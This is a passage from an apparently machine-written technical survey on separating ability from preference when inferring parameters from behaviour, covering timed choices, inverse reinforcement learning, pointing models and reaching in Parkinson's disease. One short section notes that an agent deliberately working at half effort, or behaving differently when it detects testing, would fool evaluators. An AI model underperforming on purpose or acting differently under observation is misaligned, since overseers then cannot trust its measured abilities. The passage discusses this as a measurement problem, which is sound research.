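which gives $k = 2$ however much the payment means to her.

This safer formula needs more data. Suppose individual times have a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds and Ella does 100 trials at each payoff. If $\rho$ exactly doubles, the estimate of $k$ from the change in time has a standard error of about 0.16. The estimate from the formula with error rates has a standard error of about 1.5, because Ella errs too rarely for 100 trials to measure her error rate precisely.

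### Setting deadlines

Deadlines produce more errors, and they let the experimenter decide how long the person looks. Iris has $k = 2$, $\rho = 5$ and a motor delay of 0.3 seconds. If she must answer within 0.5 seconds, she can look for only 0.2 seconds and errs 33.5% of the time. With a deadline of 0.8 seconds she can look for 0.5 seconds and errs 18.4% of the time. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the deadlines, then

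$$k = \frac{\ln(E_1/E_2)}{D_2 - D_1}, \qquad m = D_1 - \frac{\ln(1/2E_1)}{k}.$$

These give $k = 0.6/0.3 = 2$ and $m = 0.5 - 0.4/2 = 0.3$. Neither formula contains $\rho$, so someone who cared ten times as much about being right would make the same errors.

A third condition without a deadline then reveals Iris's preference. She errs 10% of the time, so $\rho = 1/(2 \times 0.1) = 5$. This calculation doesn't use her total time of 1.105 seconds, so that time can serve as a check on the model. If she took 1.3 seconds with the same error rate, she would be spending about 0.2 seconds on something the model leaves out, such as idling.

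The deadlines have to bind, meaning they must be shorter than the time the person would otherwise take. A deadline of 1.5 seconds would not affect Iris. For someone with the same eyes and hands but a $\rho$ of only 1.2, even the 0.5-second deadline would not bind, because they would answer after 0.39 seconds. The observer would notice this because the person's times and errors would be the same under both deadlines.

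### When effort is a choice

All of this assumes that the person looks as hard as they can in every condition. Suppose instead that they choose an effort level $e$ from 0 to 1 and see at speed $ke$.

Jonas has the same motor delay as Iris, but his perceptual speed at full effort is 4, twice that of Iris. A correct answer is worth 10 to him, and each second at effort $e$ costs him $1 + 4e^2$. The time he needs to gather a given amount of evidence is proportional to $1/e$, so the total cost is proportional to $1/e + 4e$, which is lowest at $e = \tfrac12$. Jonas therefore works at half effort, with a perceptual speed of 2 and a cost of 2 per second. His effective $\rho$ is then 5, so without a deadline he behaves exactly like Iris.

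Doubling the payoff for accuracy does not help tell them apart, because his optimal effort does not depend on that payoff. Both slow by 0.35 seconds, so the observer concludes that $k = 2$ and $\rho = 5$ for each of them.

Deadlines do change Jonas's effort. At 0.5 seconds he tries fully and errs 22.5% of the time. At 0.8 seconds he relaxes to about two thirds of full effort and errs 13.3% of the time. The deadline formulas then give a perceptual speed of 1.76 and a motor delay of 0.04 seconds, so the observer would think that Jonas sees worse than Iris. These estimates predict a total time of 0.96 seconds in the free-response condition. He takes 1.105 seconds, so the observer can tell that something is wrong, but not what.

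Increasing the penalty for time would be a better test of effort. If the penalty per second doubled, Jonas would raise his effort to 0.71 and his apparent speed from 2 to 2.8, while Iris's speed would stay at 2. But a person who worked at half effort in every condition would pass all these tests, and the observer would report half of their real ability.

The assumption is especially doubtful when the agent can tell it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if an AI system's behaviour can depend on signs of being tested, passing a finite set of tests does not uniquely identify what underlies that behaviour.

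### Other ways to change the task

The experimenter can also vary the difficulty. If a sharper target doubled Iris's perceptual speed to 4, her error rate would fall to 5% and her total time to 0.88 seconds. Measuring her error rate and total time at two levels of difficulty gives four equations in four unknowns (two speeds, $\rho$ and $m$), which have one solution. This method assumes that Iris chooses the optimal looking time at both levels. If she doesn't, the estimate of her eyesight will be wrong. Deadlines reduce this risk because the experimenter sets the time.

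Very easy trials are also useful because almost all of Iris's total time in them would be motor delay. With a target so clear that $k = 100$, she would look for only 0.06 seconds.

The observer can measure the delay more directly with a separate ability test, such as having Iris press the key as soon as a light comes on. One free-response condition then gives both $k$ and $\rho$. The test has to measure the same delay that occurs in the main task. If it gave 0.4 seconds when the delay in the main task was 0.3, the observer would overestimate Iris's perceptual speed by 14% and underestimate $\rho$ by 12%.

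A task with a known goal, as in the earlier example with Ella, fixes $\rho$ instead of $m$, as long as the person accepts the goal. Instructions to be fast or accurate change the goal by an unknown amount, but they can still move a person along their error curve, which is enough to estimate $k$.

If the experimenter can make only one change, imposing two deadlines is probably the best choice for measuring ability, since it requires neither a known payoff nor a well-chosen looking time. The experimenter can learn about preference only after removing the deadlines. The next section describes a study of why people with Parkinson's disease reach slowly, in which the same choice arose.

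The conditions should be far apart, whatever the experimenter changes. With 100 trials at each of the two deadlines, the standard error on Iris's $k$ is about 0.84. Deadlines of 0.4 and 1.0 seconds reduce it to 0.49, and deadlines of 0.50 and 0.52 seconds raise it to about 10.

Economists face the same problem when they infer a firm's payoffs from how it responds to rivals. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, show that with a tenth of the variation in rivals' behaviour, a researcher needs about a hundred times as much data. If the payoff depends on what two rivals do jointly, the researcher needs ten thousand times as much.

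They checked this on data about American and Southwest Airlines. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 observations, so its behaviour gave little variation to learn from. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest on American's payoffs had an interval about six times as wide as the range of behaviour in the data. Narrowing the interval to the width of that range would take about 35 times as much information.

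### Letting the observer choose the environment

Cao, Rolland and their colleagues proved that an agent's behaviour in two environments can identify its reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough and the agent's limits are known. An observer who picks the environments one at a time can learn faster by basing each choice on what the agent has already done.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ambiguity about a reward into two kinds. One comes from the reward's units and zero point, which no experiment can determine. The other, which they call experimental unidentifiability, arises when the environments observed so far do not distinguish between two rewards. They prove that an observer with complete control over where actions lead can eliminate this second kind.

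Their procedure uses two kinds of environment:

1. To find the best state, the observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and eliminates half of the candidates. The same method finds the worst state.
2. In every other state, the agent can either stay or take a gamble between the best and worst states. If it is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 70%, its reward for staying is 0.7 on a scale from worst to best. The observer adjusts the chances after each experiment, halving the range of possible values for every state at once.

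With 100 states, this takes seven experiments to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven more to estimate all the rewards to within 0.01. In general, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the number of states and the permitted error.

Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a maze. In their example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. Some of these paths pass through another square, $y$, and the agent might take them by chance or because it likes $y$. Moving the walls shows which. In one new maze, the agent prefers $y$ if it can get there in four steps or fewer and $x$ takes at least 11. With a discount factor of 0.8, $y$ must then be worth at least a fifth as much as $x$.

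A greedy rule chooses the next maze by picking the one guaranteed to rule out the largest share of the remaining candidate reward functions. It provably needs at most a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. In tests on 10-by-10 grids, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Observing only one maze left an error of more than 5 in some square's reward, even with the best maze and settings tried.

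Distinguishing between possible rewards is useful only if the difference affects how well a policy performs. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose environments by regret, which is how much a policy loses compared with the best policy for the true reward. For each environment, the algorithm finds the policy with the lowest average regret over the rewards that are still plausible. The person then gives a demonstration in the environment where that average is highest.

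Suppose the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If a maze has a single corridor that passes both places, one policy reaches the goal in either case and the regret is zero. If the corridor forks, any policy goes the wrong way half the time, so a demonstration there is more informative. A maze that nobody can solve also has zero regret, because all policies do equally badly, so the rule does not select mazes where a successful demonstration is impossible.

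In one illustration, a person walks to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. Watching them repeatedly in the same maze would reveal only the nearest goal. The algorithm had located all three goals and most of the lava after three mazes that it chose.

Both methods treat the agent's abilities as known. Amin and Singh assume the agent always acts optimally. If it mistook a 70% chance of the best state for a 50% chance, an observer using the gambles would infer a reward of 0.7 when the true reward was 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues allow for mistakes by assuming a Boltzmann-rational person, but they set the inverse temperature in advance. If the person avoided a narrow path because of poor steering, someone using the algorithm could wrongly infer that the path contained lava.

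### A learned experimenter for pointing

The best conditions for measuring a person's ability depend on that ability. Deadlines of 0.5 and 0.8 seconds suit Iris, but a person with the same motor delay and a perceptual speed of 20 would make almost no errors under either, and one with a speed of 0.2 would be close to guessing under both. The experimenter should adapt the conditions to the person's answers, which requires a lot of computation between trials if the model of the person is complicated.

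In *Amortised Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation for User Models of Pointing*, Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2023) do the computation in advance by training a neural network, called the Analyst, to design the experiments and estimate the parameters.

The Analyst practises on simulated people who select a target by looking at it. Each simulated person has an ability to see, an ability to move the eyes and a preference:

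- **Perceptual noise** blurs the target's position. The blur increases with the distance between the target and the point where the person is looking, and it is smaller for large targets.
- **Oculomotor noise** makes each eye movement land off its aim point, by an amount that grows with the length of the movement.
- **The time intercept** is the fixed part of an eye movement's duration, to which the model adds an amount proportional to its length.
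- **Speed–accuracy preference**, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much the person gains by pressing a key while looking at the target and loses by pressing it while looking elsewhere. The time spent on eye movements counts against them.

The simulated person combines successive glimpses of the target into a best guess of where it is. A second neural network learns by reinforcement learning how someone with any combination of parameters should behave, so the researchers don't have to solve the task again for each new person.

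The Analyst is trained on a series of simulated people whose parameters are hidden from it. On each trial it chooses the distance and width of the target, observes the person's response, and updates its estimates of the parameters. Its reward is higher the closer these estimates are to the true values. Training counts the accuracy of later estimates as well as the current one, so the Analyst can learn to choose a trial that is useful mainly in combination with the next. Training took three to nine hours on a laptop, after which choosing a trial takes milliseconds.

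Choosing each trial based on earlier outcomes can make estimates more accurate. In a simple test, the task was to locate the middle of an S-shaped curve from yes-or-no outcomes, which is similar to finding the difficulty at which a person starts to fail. The mean squared error was 14.4 with random trials, 6.3 when the Analyst planned all its trials in advance, and 2.0 when it could adapt.

The researchers then ran three studies of pointing. They used $R^2$ to compare the true parameters with the estimates. $R^2$ is 1 if the two fall exactly on a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

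The first study estimated only movement noise. The Analyst received the total movement time and the final position, but not the smaller movements in between. $R^2$ fell from 0.80 at the lowest level of perceptual noise to 0.77 at the middle level and 0.54 at the highest. Poor eyesight and unsteady movement both make a person miss the target and correct, so more of one makes the other harder to measure. The Analyst partly compensated by placing targets closer to the starting point when perceptual noise was high.

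In the second study, the Analyst received every fixation as input and estimated three limits at once. $R^2$ was 0.76 for perceptual noise, 0.84 for oculomotor noise and 0.99 for the time intercept. The intercept is easy to recover because the input includes the duration of each step. The Analyst learned to choose small, distant targets, which require more eye movements and so provide more data per trial.

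The third study added the key press and the preference to the unknowns, making four. The estimates were less accurate than in the second study, but all four still correlated well with the true values. The preference was recovered worst, and its estimates were visibly skewed. The Analyst always chose the smallest target but varied the distance more than before. Keurulainen and colleagues suggest that people might never manage to select the smallest and most distant targets. If so, those targets would reveal little about how people trade speed for accuracy.

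Preference may be harder to recover for a simpler reason. The Analyst gets only four trials per person. Noise affects every eye movement in those trials, but the person presses the key at most once per trial. Simulated people who strongly prefer accuracy also make almost no errors, so the error rate hardly distinguishes a strong preference from a very strong one.

In all three studies, trials chosen by the Analyst gave better estimates than random ones. The third study is direct evidence that an experimenter can estimate ability and preference from the same few trials. But every person in it was simulated with the same model used to train the Analyst, and always behaved as well as their limits allowed, so the studies don't show what would happen with someone like Jonas, who varies his effort. Keurulainen and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

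The $R^2$ values also depend on how much the simulated people differ from one another. If real people varied half as much and the estimation errors stayed the same size, an $R^2$ of 0.80 would fall to about 0.5.

### Inferring abilities from tasks with different demands

When an agent cannot follow instructions or respond to payments, the observer can still vary what the task requires. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris et al., 2023) estimates several abilities of one agent at once from its successes and failures on tasks with different demands. If an agent fails to find food hidden behind a wall, it may have forgotten where the food is, be unable to get there, or not understand that hidden things still exist. If it succeeds at other tasks that require memory and navigation, the last explanation becomes more likely.

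They applied the method to 68 AI agents that had entered the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition based on experiments with animals and children. The agents had to fetch rewards of different sizes at different distances in a simulated arena. In the model, the probability of reaching a reward that the agent has seen is

$$\sigma\big(\text{navigation} - \text{distance}\times(1+\tfrac12\,\text{behind}) + \text{bias}\times\text{side}\big),$$

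where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The variable "behind" is 0 if the reward starts in front of the agent, 0.5 if it is to one side and 1 if it is behind. "Side" is −1 for left and 1 for right. An agent with a navigation ability of 2.5 reaches a reward 1 unit ahead 82% of the time and a reward 4 units ahead 18% of the time. A similar formula compares the agent's visual ability with the size of the reward. The model multiplies the two probabilities, since an agent that cannot see the reward gains nothing from being able to walk to it, and then adds some unexplained noise.

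The method estimated each agent's two abilities, its noise and any bias to the left or right from 69 tasks. Agents with similar scores could have different profiles. For example, two agents succeeded on 30% and 28% of the tasks, but the first had better navigation ability and lost more rewards because of a strong bias to the right. For agents that succeeded on 20% to 70% of the tasks, the profile predicted results on new tasks better than the average score did.

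Nobody knew the true abilities of these agents, so the researchers also ran a blind test. One team invented 30 agents and simulated their results on tests of object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. The other team had to infer from the results how each agent worked. This second team described about 75% of the agents correctly, and was especially good at spotting agents that understood object permanence but had one specific weakness. It missed the "fraudsters", which imitated understanding with simple rules such as going to where the reward was last visible.

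Omitting a relevant feature also distorted the estimates. One agent understood object permanence only in tasks with cups. The model had no feature for task type, and only the other types included platforms, so it estimated that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms. For the 13 agents built only from features in the model, the typical error in object permanence was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for all 30 agents.

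### Whether triangulation can detect a lack of motivation

The model has no term for motivation. Burden and colleagues assume that an agent wants the reward, which is reasonable for a program trained to collect rewards but less so for a child. Researchers have given Animal-AI tasks to 52 children aged 6 to 10, and some children may not think it worth crossing the arena for a small reward.

Suppose a child sees and walks perfectly but fetches only rewards that are large or nearby. Their success falls as rewards get smaller and further away, which the model also predicts for a child with poor eyesight and poor navigation, so it would estimate low abilities. Its predictions for similar tasks might still be excellent. If a child instead ignored a third of the tasks at random, their failures would not depend on the rewards' size or distance, and the model would mostly attribute them to noise.

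To separate the two explanations, the experimenter must change what the reward is worth without changing how hard the task is. The experimenter could offer two stickers instead of one for fetching the same small, distant reward. If the child now fetches it, the earlier failures were not due to a lack of ability. The tasks above vary only the size and position of the reward, and a larger reward may be both easier to see and more attractive.

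Some kinds of preference do leave a recognisable pattern. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, study propensities of language models, meaning what they tend to do as opposed to what they can do. More ability never hurts, but too much or too little of a propensity such as risk aversion can both cause failure. They therefore model success as

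$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the propensity, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the limits between which the task goes well, $a$ sets how sharp those limits are, and $A$ makes the highest probability equal to 1. For example, a model that prefers red has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue pot 101, even a slight preference for red makes it fail. If the blue pot holds 200 dollars, only a strong preference does.

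This approach predicted behaviour on new tasks, and combining propensities with abilities gave better predictions than either alone. But it is less helpful for motivation. If more of a propensity never worsens performance, $b_u$ has no effect and the formula becomes the standard one for ability. A lack of motivation then has the same form as a lack of skill, so we cannot tell them apart from the shape of the curve.

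The choice of tasks can help separate ability from preference. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote deliberately easy questions so that failures would reflect a model's tendencies rather than a lack of ability. The tasks must also allow the tendency to affect the results. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) notes that a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge affected results on tests where the accompanying text lacked the answers to half of the questions.

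The same approach would work for the child. If they ignore a large reward right in front of them, poor eyesight and poor navigation are unlikely explanations. Even if they fetch it every time, they may think one that is harder to get is not worth the effort.

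## Fitting movement data: noise, effort and the value of time

A click log gives one time and one outcome per trial, while a recording of a reach gives the hand's position at every moment. The recording contains more information, but there are also more ways to explain it. A person may reach slowly because a faster movement would miss, because it would take too much effort, or because they are in no hurry.

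A small model includes all three reasons. Suppose the endpoints of a reach scatter twice as widely if the person makes it in half the time, and that the losses from scatter and from effort both grow with the square of the speed. If the reach takes $T$ seconds, the total loss is

$$\frac{N+E}{T^2} + CT.$$

Here $N$ and $E$ are the loss from scatter and the effort in a one-second reach, and $C$ is what a second is worth to the person. The best duration is the cube root of $2(N+E)/C$, so someone with $N = E = 1$ and $C = 10$ takes 0.74 seconds. Kira has an unsteady hand (high $N$), Liam minds effort more than most (high $E$) and Mona is in no hurry (low $C$), and all three take exactly one second. Their durations change by different amounts if the target is halved in size, which quadruples $N$, or if a weight on the hand doubles $E$.

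| | $N$ | $E$ | $C$ | Time with small target | Time with weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kira | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.50 s | 1.06 s |
| Liam | 1 | 4 | 10 | 1.17 s | 1.22 s |
| Mona | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.36 s | 1.14 s |

$N$ combines a capability parameter, the variance of the motor noise, with a preference, how much the person minds missing. A steady-handed person who minded misses four times as much as Liam does would have the same times as Kira in every column. We could tell them apart only by the scatter of their endpoints, which would be twice as wide for Kira.

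*Disentangling the effects of metabolic cost and accuracy on movement speed* reports that adding mass at the hand raised the energy used in reaching, and that people slowed down about as much as they would if they were minimising that energy. But their speed was consistently lower than the one that uses the least energy. Impatience cannot explain this, because it would make people move faster. A model that also penalised inaccuracy explained the movement durations better.

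### A model of the whole movement

To use the hand's path as well as the movement's duration, researchers need a model of each time step. In the usual linear-quadratic model, each new state is a linear function of the last state and the command, and the cost, or negative reward, grows with the square of errors and commands. Emanuel Todorov adapted this model to human movement in 2005 by adding noise that grows with the command, because strong muscle commands are more variable than weak ones.

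The state $x_t$ lists quantities such as the position and velocity of the hand. The person sends a command $u_t$ and receives an observation $y_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + V\xi_t + \epsilon_t Cu_t, \qquad y_t = Hx_t + W\omega_t + \delta_t Dx_t.$$

The Greek letters are random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The person never knows $x_t$ exactly, so they keep a belief $b_t$ about it and act on that:

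$$b_{t+1} = Ab_t + Bu_t + K_t(y_t - Hb_t), \qquad u_t = -L_tb_t.$$

The person predicts where the hand will be, corrects the prediction by part of the difference between it and what they sense, and sends a command proportional to the corrected prediction. The full model also adds noise to the belief itself. The person aims to minimise the expected sum of $x_t^\top Qx_t + u_t^\top Ru_t$ over a fixed number of steps.

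| Symbol | Meaning | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| $A$, $B$ | How the arm moves by itself and in response to commands | Capability |
| $V$, $C$ | Motor noise that is constant, or grows with the command | Capability |
| $H$ | What the senses can detect | Capability |
| $W$, $D$ | Sensory noise that is constant, or grows with the signal | Capability |
| $Q$ | Cost of being in the wrong place or at the wrong speed | Reward weight |
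| $R$ | Cost of effort | Reward weight |
| $K_t$, $L_t$ | Trust in the senses, and strength of response to the belief | Follow from all the others |

If all the noise were constant, the best $L_t$ would not depend on it. Noise that grows with the command gives the person a reason to send smaller commands, just as a cost of effort does. A single-step reach shows this. If the target is 10 cm away, the effort cost is $r$ times the squared command, and the motor noise has a standard deviation of $c$ times the command, the best command is

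$$u = \frac{10}{1+r+c^2}.$$

A person with $r = 0.25$ and no noise aims for 8 cm, and so does a person with $c = 0.5$ who does not mind effort. A third person has neither problem but sees poorly. They expect targets to lie around the starting point with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and their visual error has a standard deviation of 5 cm. Their best estimate of the target's position gives 80% of the weight to what they see and 20% to the starting point, so they also move 8 cm on average.

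| Limit or cost | Average movement | Scatter, target at 10 cm | Scatter, target at 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 80% of the distance | 0 | 0 |
| Motor noise | 80% of the distance | 4 cm | 8 cm |
| Perceptual noise | 80% of the distance | 4 cm | 4 cm |

At 10 cm, the observer cannot tell the person with the unsteady hand from the person with poor eyesight, even by their scatter, and needs data from a second distance to do so.

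In this model, an observer who sees only movements cannot separate strength from dislike of effort, whatever distances they test. Suppose a person's muscles weaken, so each command moves the arm half as far, with half the noise. The person then needs commands twice as large, which take four times the effort. If they also came to mind effort a quarter as much, they would move exactly as before. The observer can estimate how much the person minds moving the arm, but must also measure the commands to tell how much of that comes from weak muscles.

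### Inferring costs when the belief is hidden

An experimenter can film the hand but cannot see what the person believes about it. This makes it hard to compute how probable a recorded movement is, because the next position depends on the belief, and the belief depends on everything the person has sensed so far. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, solve this by keeping a running estimate of the belief alongside the recorded state. For each candidate set of parameters, the method works as follows:

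1. Compute the person's best $K_t$ and $L_t$. Because the noise depends on the command, neither can be optimised alone, so Todorov's procedure improves them in turn until they settle.
2. Start with a normal distribution over what the person believes.
3. Work out the joint distribution of the next state and the next belief. It is not exactly normal, because the noise multiplies an uncertain belief, so replace it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance.
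4. Record how probable this distribution makes the position that the hand actually reached.
5. Use that position to update the distribution over the person's belief, and return to step 3.

The product of the probabilities from step 4 is the approximate likelihood, and an optimiser searches for the parameters that make it largest.

Step 5 attributes each difference between expected and observed movement partly to the person's belief and partly to motor noise. Suppose the observer estimates, give or take 2 cm, that a person believes the target is 10 cm away. The person moves half the believed distance, with a motor noise of 1 cm. The observer expects a movement of 5 cm and sees one of 7 cm. The best guess is that motor noise caused 1 cm of the difference and that the other 1 cm came from a belief that the target was 12 cm away.

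Schultheis and colleagues first tested the method on simulated single-joint reaches. The unknowns were the penalties on final speed, on final acceleration and on the commands sent during the reach. From 100 simulated reaches, they recovered the logarithms of these penalties with typical errors of 0.02 to 0.03, which means errors of 2% to 3% in the penalties themselves if the logarithms are natural. They could also track the simulated agent's beliefs about position, velocity and acceleration from a noisy record of position alone.

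The form of the noise mattered a great deal. Fitting the same reaches with a model that had no command-dependent noise raised the average error from 0.027 to 1.766. These errors are in natural logarithms, so 1.766 is a factor of almost six. Giving that model the correct average amount of noise reduced the error only to 0.702, a factor of two. The single-step reach shows one possible reason. If the true values are $r = 0.01$ and $c = 0.3$, an observer who leaves out $c$ needs $r = 0.1$ to explain the same command, and concludes that the person minds effort ten times as much as they do.

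The method also produced convincing imitations of a rhesus monkey's reaches, although nobody knows the monkey's true costs. In all these tests the researchers treated the noise as known, because movement scientists often have good models of noise but know much less about costs. The tests therefore show how to infer preference when ability is known.

### Estimating noise and costs together

Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, estimate both from the same movements. They also drop the assumption that the dynamics are linear, which fails even for an arm with two joints. Their method instead approximates the dynamics as linear around each point of the recorded path. Because that path is already known, the method does not have to search for a new one for each set of parameters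 it tries. It reconstructs plausible commands to choose where to center the approximation, but treats the real commands as unobserved when computing the likelihood.

The main unknowns were the penalties on commands and on final speed, and the levels of motor noise and observation noise. For each task, Straub and colleagues simulated 50 movements with each of 100 sets of parameters. They compared their method with a maximum causal entropy model, in which variability comes from randomness in the choice of commands and there is no observation noise. The table gives the median error as a fraction of the true value.

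| Task | Belief-tracking method | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging a pendulum upright | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

The estimates for the arm were typically within 11% of the truth, while those for the cart were often off by 40% or more. The simpler model estimated the noise poorly even when the researchers gave it the true commands.

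These simulated agents have constant noise, but a person may be able to reduce theirs with effort, for example by tensing the arm or concentrating harder. *Reward Pays the Cost of Noise Reduction in Motor and Cognitive Control* includes this possibility in a model of movement, where a larger reward can make reducing the noise worthwhile. An estimate of motor noise at one level of reward would then partly reflect how much the person cared, like the apparent perceptual speed of Jonas, who works at half effort.

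### Detours to see better

Movements made to gain information help separate perception from preference. Straub and colleagues used a task in which an agent must reach a target in a room with a light at horizontal position 5. The agent's visual error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ times its distance from the light. The agent may also like being near the light for its own sake, which the model represents as a cost of $c$ times the squared distance from it.

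An agent that walks to the light before turning back to the target may have poor eyesight or may like light. If the target is at position 0, an agent with $\sigma = 0.2$ that looked once from there would misjudge its own position by about 1 unit, so a detour could reduce its squared error by up to 1. For an agent with $\sigma = 0.02$, the reduction would be at most 0.01. If the effort penalty for the detour is 0.5, only the agent with poor eyesight has a reason to take it for the information. The detour therefore provides evidence about $\sigma$ that a straight walk would not.

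The rest of the path helps rule out a preference for light. An agent that sees poorly makes larger errors in the dark, corrects them as it nears the light, and can leave once it knows where it is, whereas an agent that likes the light gains by staying longer. An experimenter could also light the whole room, which would remove the detour only if the agent took it in order to see.

In one demonstration, the simulated agent had $\sigma = 0.2$ and no liking for light. Straub and colleagues recovered values close to both from 100 of its walks. The maximum causal entropy model missed the perceptual uncertainty and inferred that the agent liked the lit side of the room. The methods differed less across 100 other sets of parameters, in which every agent liked the light at least a little. They estimated that liking about equally well, and the maximum causal entropy model located the target more accurately.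 However, it failed completely to estimate $\sigma$, which the belief-tracking method recovered fairly well.

The approximation assumes the agent has one best guess with a bell-shaped error around it, so it would probably fail for someone who thinks the target is in either the left corner or the right one. Straub and colleagues also expect ambiguous solutions to become more common as the number of unknown parameters grows.

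### Catching fireflies

These models assume that people understand their own bodies and the task. Inverse rational control allows for mistaken beliefs, which matters because they can look like unusual preferences. The agent still chooses the best actions according to its internal model, which the observer has to infer. Earlier work by Wu and colleagues, which used a task with two boxes of food, allowed only a few distinct states and actions. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to continuous movement.

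They tested it on a task that neuroscientists give to animals in virtual reality. A "firefly" flashes on the ground and disappears. The animal steers towards the place it remembers and earns a reward if it stops close enough. The texture on the ground gives a noisy impression of speed but contains no landmarks, so the animal has to keep track of its position by adding up its movements.

The method first trains a neural network to perform the task well under every combination of parameters, including ones that are wrong about the task. The parameters describe how far the agent thinks a push on the controls will move it, how noisy it thinks its movements and senses are, and what it thinks the reward is. A second program then searches for the combination that makes the recorded steering most probable. Because the observer cannot know what the agent sensed, the program averages over 50 simulated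 sequences of sensations.

Kwon and colleagues estimated what simulated agents believed about the effects of their forward and turning controls, along with a parameter of the reward. The estimates were close to the true values with 500 fireflies and about 5 to 15 time steps for each. With fewer fireflies, the likelihood was more uneven and its peak was further from the true values.

Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in an earlier paper with the same title, say that recovering both rewards and dynamics is ill-posed in general but solvable if the model is constrained enough. They also studied a version in which the agent moves along a line and gets no feedback on the way, which is simple enough to show which parameters could trade off. Suppose an agent thinks that each step adds an error of 0.3 and that it has to stop within 1 unit of the firefly. After nine steps it expects an error of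 0.9, so it gives itself a 73% chance of success. An agent that thinks each step adds 0.6 and that 2 units is close enough also gives itself a 73% chance. If the two agents value success and effort equally, they will think the same fireflies are worth chasing. The actual scatter of their stops doesn't distinguish them, because it shows how noisy their movements are, not how noisy they believe their movements to be.

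A false belief about the controls is easier to recognise. An agent that thinks each push carries it 25% further than it does will stop 1 unit short of a firefly 5 units away and 2 units short of one 10 units away. An agent that stops early to save effort must still stop close enough to get the reward, so its shortfall cannot keep growing with distance.

As in the two-box task, predicting the agent's behaviour well does not guarantee correct parameters. Daptardar and colleagues add that the method considers only rational agents when it looks for the best fit. It will therefore find some set of beliefs and rewards for a real animal even if the animal does not plan in this way.

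### What a second is worth

The linear-quadratic models take the duration of a movement as given, so they cannot explain why a person chose it. If people minimised only effort, and slower movements always took less effort, they would move extremely slowly. Berret and Jean (2016), in *Why Don't We Move Slower?*, assume that time also has a cost and infer this cost from how long people's movements take.

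At the best duration, the effort saved by taking slightly longer equals the cost of the extra time, so an observer can use durations to infer how fast the cost of time grows. If the effort of a reach is $D^2/2T^2$, where $D$ is the distance in units of 10 cm, taking longer saves effort at a rate of $D^2/T^3$ per second. If a person takes 0.5 seconds for 10 cm, 0.65 seconds for 20 cm and 0.9 seconds for 30 cm, the cost of time must be growing at rates of 8, 14.6 and 12.3 at those times. The observer can trace the whole cost curve this way without assuming its shape.

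For reaching, Berret and Jean found that the total penalty for elapsed time followed an S-shaped curve. The penalty added by each further moment rose steeply to a maximum and then declined more slowly. For rapid eye movements, each further moment added less than the one before, which fits earlier evidence on how people discount delayed rewards.

The shape depends on the model of effort. If effort in the example fell with the fourth power of duration instead of the square, the rates would be 64, 69 and 30, and the rise would almost disappear. Leaving out accuracy also distorts the estimate. Kira values a second at 10, but an observer who counted only her effort would see her saving effort at a rate of 2 per second and conclude that she values a second at 2.

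Any error about the person's body also affects the estimate. Two people may reach at the same speed although one has a heavier arm. If moving that arm takes twice the effort, its owner must value time twice as much. *Vigour of self-paced reaching movement* describes this problem and addresses it by including the mechanical effort of each person's movements in the model. Here, an observer has to measure a capability separately to interpret a preference.

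Another approach derives the value of time from the reward. Shadmehr et al. (2016), in *A Representation of Effort in Decision-Making and Motor Control*, argue that saving energy cannot be the only concern, because people move faster for larger rewards. In their model, a reward worth $\alpha$ now is worth only $\alpha/(1+\gamma T)$ after $T$ seconds. This explains why people move faster for larger rewards, but short movements reveal little about $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ individually. For reaches of 0.3 to 1 second, a person with $\alpha = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ would choose durations within about 3% of those chosen by someone who wants the object less but is also less patient, with $\alpha = 5.5$ and $\gamma = 0.2$.

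### Why people with Parkinson's disease move slowly

People with Parkinson's disease move slowly, a symptom called bradykinesia. One explanation is that their fast movements are inaccurate, so they slow down to compensate. *Why Don't We Move Faster?* (Mazzoni, Hristova and Krakauer, 2007) tested this by requiring people to move at fixed speeds, which serves the same purpose as the deadlines in the timed choice.

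Seven patients and seven people of similar age reached for targets 6, 12 or 16 cm away without seeing their hand. Each condition required a peak speed within a set range, from 17–37 cm/s in the slowest condition to 77–97 cm/s in the fastest, and lasted until the person had made 20 movements within that range. There was no time limit, and people started each movement when they were ready.

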